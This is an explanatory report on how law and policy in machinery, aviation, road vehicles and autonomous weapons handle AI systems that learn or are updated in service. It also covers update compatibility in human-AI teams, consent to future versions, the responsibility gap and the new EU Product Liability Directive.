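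Suppose a warehouse owner doubles its robots' top speed from 1.5 to 3 m/s, a change the manufacturer didn't plan. With brakes that slow a robot at 2 m/s², the stopping distance rises from about 0.6 m to 2.25 m, not counting the distance covered during the reaction time. If the owner then has to add a longer-range scanner and connect it to the safety controls, the modification is substantial. The owner has to carry out the new assessment, but doesn't have to repeat tests on other machines in the same installation that the change doesn't affect.

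The same change would probably not be substantial if the owner could deal with the extra risk by painting lines on the floor and training the packers, even though people could still be in more danger than before. The definition also excludes foreseen changes, so the original risk assessment is the main protection against a bad planned update.

### A law that is still changing

Until July 2026, a machine with a high-risk AI safety component was due to come under both the European Union's machinery law and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed most of this overlap. The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the machinery law through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August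 2028.

These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on, among other things, risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rule on feedback loops is one of these, so a warehouse robot that learns from its own choices may eventually have to meet it. The AI Act's exemption for changes planned in advance is not among the rules they must reflect, but the machinery law has its own version, under which a change that the manufacturer planned cannot be a substantial modification.

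Unless the Commission acts early, manufacturers' main rules for self-evolving machines will be the few paragraphs already in Annex III for about 18 months. Notified bodies will also have to revise their guidance, because one sheet they agreed in 2025 tells them to check machines against the AI Act under a provision that no longer applies to machinery.

The Commission's guide to the new law could settle some of this, but the part on AI has not appeared. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions and slow progress on substantial modification. The software company IBF Solutions, which follows the drafting in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November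 2026, covering protection against corruption of software, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafters still disagreed about AI in October.

Even a finished guide would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading may therefore have to withdraw a product if the court later chooses the broad one, while following the broad reading may mean paying for an assessment that was not needed.

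### Aircraft

Aviation regulators distinguish locked models from models that keep learning in operation (online learning), a distinction the machinery law leaves unclear. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers locked models but not online learning. Drafts of a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, have a similar scope. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025.

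None of these documents prohibits learning in flight, but a company that wants to certify a learning component has no standard way to show that the component complies. For small uncrewed aircraft, the ASTM method of surrounding an untrusted function with a verified guard may avoid this problem.

Many flight control systems adjust their gains for speed and altitude using a table that engineers calculated and tested beforehand. The X-15-3's controller instead calculated its own gain in flight, which made the possible settings much harder to test in advance.

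When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft design, aviation law classifies the change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. The regulator examines major changes itself and lets approved companies handle many minor ones. For software, engineers analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant verification. This analysis is difficult for a retrained network because the engineers cannot identify which part changed.

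Under DO-178C, the airborne software standard, engineers can change the data that a program reads from a separate file and check only the new file, provided they have verified the program for every permitted value. Suppose a program warns the pilot when the aircraft exceeds a set speed, and engineers have verified it for any setting from 150 to 200 knots. The airline can then change the setting from 170 to 180 without repeating all the software tests. A neural network's weights are also data, but engineers can seldom verify every permitted combination of thousands of weights. The certified regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculated are an early attempt to do this for small networks.

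The July 2026 amendments also require the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components in aircraft. Those requirements still take effect through aviation law, as they now do through machinery law for machines.

### Road vehicles

Machinery law's definition of a safety component doesn't suit driverless cars. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) points out that virtually every part of a driverless car that matters for safety is also necessary for driving. Unless the manufacturer designs the car with a separate safety system, regulators can't approve the safety parts alone and let the manufacturer change the rest freely. Regulators have concentrated on controlling updates and monitoring the car's behaviour on the road.

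UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and many other countries apply, requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing software updates. Its certificate lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything that the authorities approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may have to have the approval extended. The manufacturer must also record which software each vehicle has. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

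This works well for a locked model, since engineers can identify and test each new version as a discrete update. If a car adjusted its own braking overnight, they would have no such update to assess. The rule does not mention online learning, but a manufacturer would find it very hard to comply while letting an approved function change by itself.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires a recorder that stores events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must be able to identify the software that was running at the time. Crashes can therefore be assigned to software versions, which solves part of the problem with Waymo's combined mileage. By early 2026, UN negotiators had drafted broader rules for automated driving that rely on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and in-service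 reporting.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a government minister authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once the vehicle is on the road, the company has to ensure that it can still drive itself safely and legally, even if an update or a change in traffic alters its behaviour. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including how much evidence a company needs for each update.

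### Waymo's recalls and the freeway restriction

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers must recall vehicles if they find a safety defect. A recall of a driverless fleet is often a software update that the cars receive at the depot. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

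Waymo's first recall shows why updating software across a fleet can work well. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars ran the same software, so they made the same mistake in predicting how the truck would move. Waymo corrected the fault and updated the whole fleet within about a month, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

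In November 2026, Waymo issued two safety recalls on one day, and Carscoops reported at the end of the month that one still had no fix. After identifying a defect, engineers may need weeks to find a correction that doesn't cause new problems. Until then, the company has to accept the risk or restrict what the cars do.

California imposed such a restriction on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune. Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

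Restricting the operating domain, as NASA's F/A-18 team also did, took effect immediately and needed no new software. The restriction fits the evidence, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excluded freeways and so could not show that its cars were safe there. But it works only if the danger is confined to conditions that the cars can recognise. If the fault lies in how the cars interpret police vehicles, they could make the same mistake at a roadblock in a city.

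### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that learn.

US military policy requires new tests after a change to a weapon's operating state. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a cause. The tests must show that the weapon still has its safety features and works as intended. If a drone learned from one mission to recognise a new kind of vehicle, the military would have to test it again before relying on that ability. In practice this rules out continuous learning in any function that affects targeting, because the weapon would have to leave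 service after every change.

Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They may also have to review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. Moving a weapon from open sea to a crowded harbour, for example, could therefore require a new review even if its software stays the same.

In a war, retesting could delay updates until they are out of date. If an opponent changes its camouflage every two weeks and a test campaign takes four, the camouflage will have changed twice by the time an update passes. A commander might want the weapon to adapt on its own, but would have little evidence that it would still distinguish soldiers from civilians. By the 3/n rule, showing that a new version attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements would take 3,000 realistic trials without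 an error. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which saves time but doesn't provide the missing evidence.

The directive is department policy rather than a treaty or an act of Congress, so the department can revise it without a vote. It also doesn't bind other countries.

### Which sectors forbid change and which limit it

| | EU machinery | Aircraft | Road vehicles | US autonomous weapons |
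|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it change itself in service? | Yes, if the change cannot create a hazard | No standard way to certify it | Update rules assume that the manufacturer supplies each change | Not banned, but changes to its operating state require new tests |
| Who approves a change? | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for certified self-evolving systems | The regulator, or an approved company for many minor changes | Under UN rules, an authority if approved functions change; in the US, no federal approval before release | The military, with senior review of substantially different weapons |
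| What needs new tests? | Whatever the change could make unsafe | Everything the change could affect | Approved functions that the update affects | Safety features and intended operation |
| What must the records show? | Safety software versions for five years and self-evolving systems' safety decisions for one | The approved configuration of each aircraft | Installed software and, for automated lane keeping, key events | Enough for relevant staff to audit the technology |

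The rules differ partly because of what each system can do when something goes wrong. A warehouse robot can usually stop, so a fixed guard can make much of its learning acceptable. An airliner has to keep flying, so regulators want to know how its software behaves before takeoff. An attack on the wrong target cannot be undone, so the military needs the evidence before using a weapon.

A US company can release new driving software without federal approval, while a European manufacturer may have to get approval first. The physical risks, such as a car stopping on a freeway, are the same in both places, so they do not explain the difference. The rules differ because, long before cars could learn, US lawmakers chose to let manufacturers certify their own vehicles and European lawmakers chose to require approval from an authority.

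A company could put the same route-learning software in a warehouse robot, a delivery drone and a driverless van. It could let the robot learn within a defined space, but would probably have to lock the drone's software before certification and send the van its new routes as tested updates. The simplest design for all three would do all the learning outside the machines. The company would collect their trip data, train one new version centrally and test it against each sector's rules. The robot would then adapt more slowly, even though the law would let it adapt faster.

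## Trust, consent and responsibility when a system changes

An update that passes every test can still surprise the people who work with a system, because they have learned how the old version behaves. Packers may know that a warehouse robot always stops for someone kneeling in its path but is slow to notice people who step out from behind a shelf, so they kneel without worrying and take care near the shelves. If an update makes the robot better at noticing people who step out but worse at stopping for people who kneel, the robot may make fewer errors overall and still hit more people.

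### When a more accurate version makes a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that an update could make an AI more accurate but make the team of worker and AI less successful. In the study, online workers played a game in which an AI judged whether products were defective. For each product, the worker could accept the AI's recommendation or work out the answer alone. Workers did best if they learned which products the AI tended to get wrong.

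For example, suppose a worker gains 4 cents for accepting a correct AI recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and gets nothing for working alone. The AI is right about 80 of 100 products, and all 20 errors concern small blue ones. A worker who has noticed this accepts only the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 85%, but all 15 errors are among the 80 products the worker trusts it with. Until the worker notices, they accept 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earn 20 cents.

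Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version of a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the new version in 95, but the new version is wrong in four of the cases the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
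|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 |
| Old version wrong | 9 | 1 |

The compatibility is 86/90, or about 95.6%, and the AI's errors have fallen from ten to five. But an experienced user who always checked and corrected the ten difficult cases used to make no errors and will now make four.

A score of 95.6% is close to the worst possible here, because a version with only five errors can't score below 85/90, or 94.4%. Such a version would score about 95% if its errors were unrelated to the old version's. Developers should therefore report how many new errors there are and what they are, as well as the score, since four unnecessary stops matter much less than four missed packers.

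In three high-stakes prediction tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that current learning methods did not produce compatible updates. Ordinary training has no reason to, since it treats a new error like any other. They added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 counts each new error twice. Suppose a developer can choose between the version above, which makes five errors, four of them new, and another that makes seven errors, one of them new. Ordinary training selects the first because its loss is 5 rather than 7. With λ at 1, the losses are 9 and 8, so training selects the second. This is better for the experienced user, who would make one error instead of four, but worse for a new employee who accepts every recommendation and would make seven instead of five.

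In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the penalty for each user because the best balance between compatibility and accuracy depends on the user. This improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. These figures do not measure how well people made decisions with the updated systems. Personal versions, like local versions at hospitals, also each have less evidence behind them.

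A developer could instead release the more accurate version and tell users where it has changed. This works if the new errors follow a pattern that people can recognise, such as errors on torn labels, but not if they are scattered. It also works only for people the developer can reach, and a visitor to the warehouse has no way of knowing which version a vehicle is running.

### Relying on past behaviour

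Most people expect a machine that has worked reliably to keep doing so, even if they have no idea how it works. The TAS Functionality Node's *Ethics* page calls this "naïve trust". People's trust in the developer, manufacturer and seller supports this expectation. When a system's functions can change, its reliability over time is harder to assess and its past actions are a poorer guide to what it will do next. The node's researchers conclude that this threatens both people's trust in the system and its trustworthiness (the qualities that justify relying on it).

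This argument is convincing for a robot that can change in any way, but too pessimistic for one that can change only within fixed limits. If a verified guard keeps the robot below 0.3 m/s near people, its record on speed remains good evidence after it learns a new route, though its record on routes does not. Someone deciding whether to rely on the robot needs to know which parts of its behaviour are fixed, and this may be easier to explain to a packer than how the robot learns.

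The node's ethicists also reviewed the literature on trust in adaptive systems. The main problems they identified were that people could not explain the systems and that the systems' behaviour fluctuated. In that literature, researchers favour building ethics into the design, with enforceable standards backed by regulation and law. A literature review shows what researchers worry about more than what users experience, so the node planned to interview developers and users.

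Those two problems need different remedies. A locked neural network may be impossible to explain but does the same thing every day, so better explanations would help its users. The balancing robot's adaptive gain is easy to explain, but because the robot may respond differently tomorrow, its users need limits on the gain and a record of its value.

### Does consent cover the next version?

The node's researchers connect consent to the same assumption, since people agree to a technology based on what they know about its function and how reliably it performs. Suppose a patient recovering from surgery agrees to use a powered walking aid after a doctor explains that it will help less as the patient gets stronger. If the device lowers its help from 60% to 40% of the effort, it is doing what the patient agreed to. But if an update lets it climb stairs, the patient faces a risk of falling that nobody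 mentioned. The original consent doesn't reasonably cover this, even if the new version is safer on average.

A patient can consent to future versions of a system if the consent form describes the range of change and the risks within that range. A form that asks the patient to accept "all future improvements" describes neither, and has the same weakness as a change plan that lets a product's performance vary without limit.

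Patients should hear about a change outside the range beforehand and be able to refuse it. But the company could install an urgent safety correction at once and explain it promptly, because waiting for everyone's agreement could leave some people in danger. For changes inside the range, a record that people can consult may be enough. If every update came with a notice, a nurse who uses 15 systems with monthly updates would get 180 notices a year and would probably stop reading them before an important one arrived.

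A useful notice would focus on behaviour changes that affect what people should do. The statement "Accuracy has improved from 90% to 95%" is true of the update in the table, but it leaves out the four cases in which users need to take more care.

A walking aid that learns every night has no separate versions for its maker to announce. The maker could instead have the device notify the patient at set points, such as when its help first falls below half, and let the patient pause the learning or restore earlier settings. Without a way to stop the learning, a patient who changes their mind about it can only stop using the device.

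The TAS Functionality Node is studying how to regulate the first human trials of nanoswarms, groups of tiny particles that might one day deliver cancer drugs. When it introduced teenagers to the research, they were excited but worried about autonomy and unknown long-term effects. If doctors could not remove or deactivate the particles, withdrawing consent after treatment began would achieve little, so doctors and patients would have to agree beforehand on how the particles would be allowed to behave.

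Individual consent also can't protect everyone a system affects. Pedestrians don't agree to share a street with each new version of a driverless car, and a packer who objects to an update may have to choose between accepting it and losing the job. Regulators' approval and consultation with staff have to give these people much of the protection that consent gives a patient.

### The dispute over "autonomous"

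Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives, three researchers at the TAS Functionality Node, think the word "autonomous" confuses questions of responsibility. The node's *Hasta la vista baby* summarises their argument, which uses the killer robot from the *Terminator* films as an example. The robot adapts and makes decisions, but they say it isn't autonomous because someone else sets its goals and limits. Calling it autonomous implies that it is a moral agent and could answer for its bad decisions, although nobody can fine or imprison a computer. They want language that leaves responsibility with the people who design, develop and operate such systems.

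Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, accepts that the word "autonomy" is blurry but defends it as a useful name for these systems' growing independence from human control, which distinguishes them from older technology. Engineers who built automatic machines tried to foresee every situation, whereas autonomous machines work differently. Bächle also thinks that arguing over whether machines can really be autonomous distracts from how they change people's relations to the world.

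Smith and colleagues are right that the word can mislead, especially when a company says that its robot "decided" to do something. But a new word would not settle who should be responsible for a robot that learns something dangerous. A lawyer could call the robot a "highly automated system" and still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. The argument starts from the principle that people are fairly to blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Suppose the warehouse robot slowly learns to pass closer to people and then seriously injures a kneeling packer. The developer did not choose the new distance and could not have predicted it, the warehouse manager did not know about it, and the robot has no understanding of right and wrong.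 If all this is true, nobody is to blame for the injury.

The European Parliament warned in 2017 that ordinary liability rules were inadequate for robots that learn from their own experience and interact with their surroundings in unforeseeable ways, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

One reply is that the argument requires too much foresight before assigning blame. The developer could not have predicted the exact distance, but could easily have predicted that a robot free to change its distance from people might come too close. The developer still chose to release it without a limit. People already judge others this way. Someone who leaves a dog loose near a playground can be to blame for a bite without knowing which child it would bite.

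This closes much of the gap and puts the blame on decisions about limits, tests and monitoring. It also means the gap shrinks with experience, because after the first near miss with a kneeling packer, a developer who does nothing can't claim the danger was unforeseeable. A developer also shouldn't escape blame by choosing not to look for near misses. The gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the robot still learned something no expert expected.

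It can also remain when many people each contributed a little. A supplier may have retrained the vision software, the manufacturer approved it using a slightly outdated test, and the manager moved the packing tables. Perhaps none of them deserves serious blame alone. A company might be responsible as a whole even if none of its employees is. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether the usual view that companies can be morally responsible implies that intelligent machines can be too. In practice, a company can pay compensation and change its procedures, whereas punishing the robot would do nothing for the packer.

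The responsibility gap still matters if robots injure fewer people than human drivers did. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert, 2023) weighs the reduction in injuries against the value of rectificatory justice, which concerns what wrongdoers owe the people they have wronged. If robots cut injuries from ten a year to two, eight people escape harm, but the other two may have nobody who owes them an apology. It would be hard to justify eight more injuries to avoid this loss, but the loss is a good reason to make sure that somebody at least has to investigate and pay.

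### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive expressly treats software as a product.

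A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects the product. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The warehouse robot's manufacturer therefore can't excuse an injury simply by showing that the robot taught itself the dangerous behaviour.

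Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a company sells a robot that later learns to pass too close to people and injures someone. If the company can still update the robot, it can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

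A company can also still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was within the company's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. A manufacturer might argue that no expert could have predicted the robot's new behaviour. The packer's lawyer could reply that the defect was the robot's freedom to learn such behaviour, which experts could have discovered before the sale. Courts will have to choose between these descriptions of the defect. If they accept the manufacturer's, some of the responsibility gap could return, although the directive lets member states restrict this defence.

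The rules on updates affect users as well as manufacturers:

- A better new version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a company can improve a product without admitting a fault.
- The directive creates no duty to supply updates, but a manufacturer may be liable for harm caused by the lack of one that safety required. European Union's *Recital 31*, part of the Cyber Resilience Act, places the duty to supply security updates in that act.
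- A user who negligently fails to install a safety update may receive less compensation, or none.
- Warnings can't make a defective product safe, and a contract can't remove the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

The last of these restricts what a company can gain from consent. A patient who accepts an update to the walking aid, along with a page of warnings, can still claim compensation if the update is defective. But refusing a safety update because they prefer the old version may weaken a patient's claim, so the notice should explain this too.

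Learning can also extend the period for claiming compensation. An injured person's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the preamble treats the product as newly supplied on the date of the change. Claims over a robot sold in 2027 and substantially modified in 2030 could then be made until 2040 instead of 2037. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial change may also bring an older product under the new rules. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product-safety law, and machinery law excludes changes the manufacturer planned. If a robot's unplanned learning changed it a little every night, someone would have to decide which night's change made it a new product.

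An injured packer would struggle to prove any of this without the company's records. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the packer need only show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the injury, and the company can try to rebut this. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that under Germany's version of these rules, courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence, although a third party's refusal does not create a presumption of defect.

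These rules give manufacturers a reason to keep data on a robot's safety decisions for longer than the machinery law requires. That law lets them delete the data after a year, but an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. By deleting the data earlier, a manufacturer could lose evidence that the robot behaved properly.

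Some national laws were not ready as the deadline approached. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report.

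The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is never used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so if an update to recruitment software wrongly keeps someone off a shortlist, that person has to rely on other laws. In many such cases that will mean national law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025.
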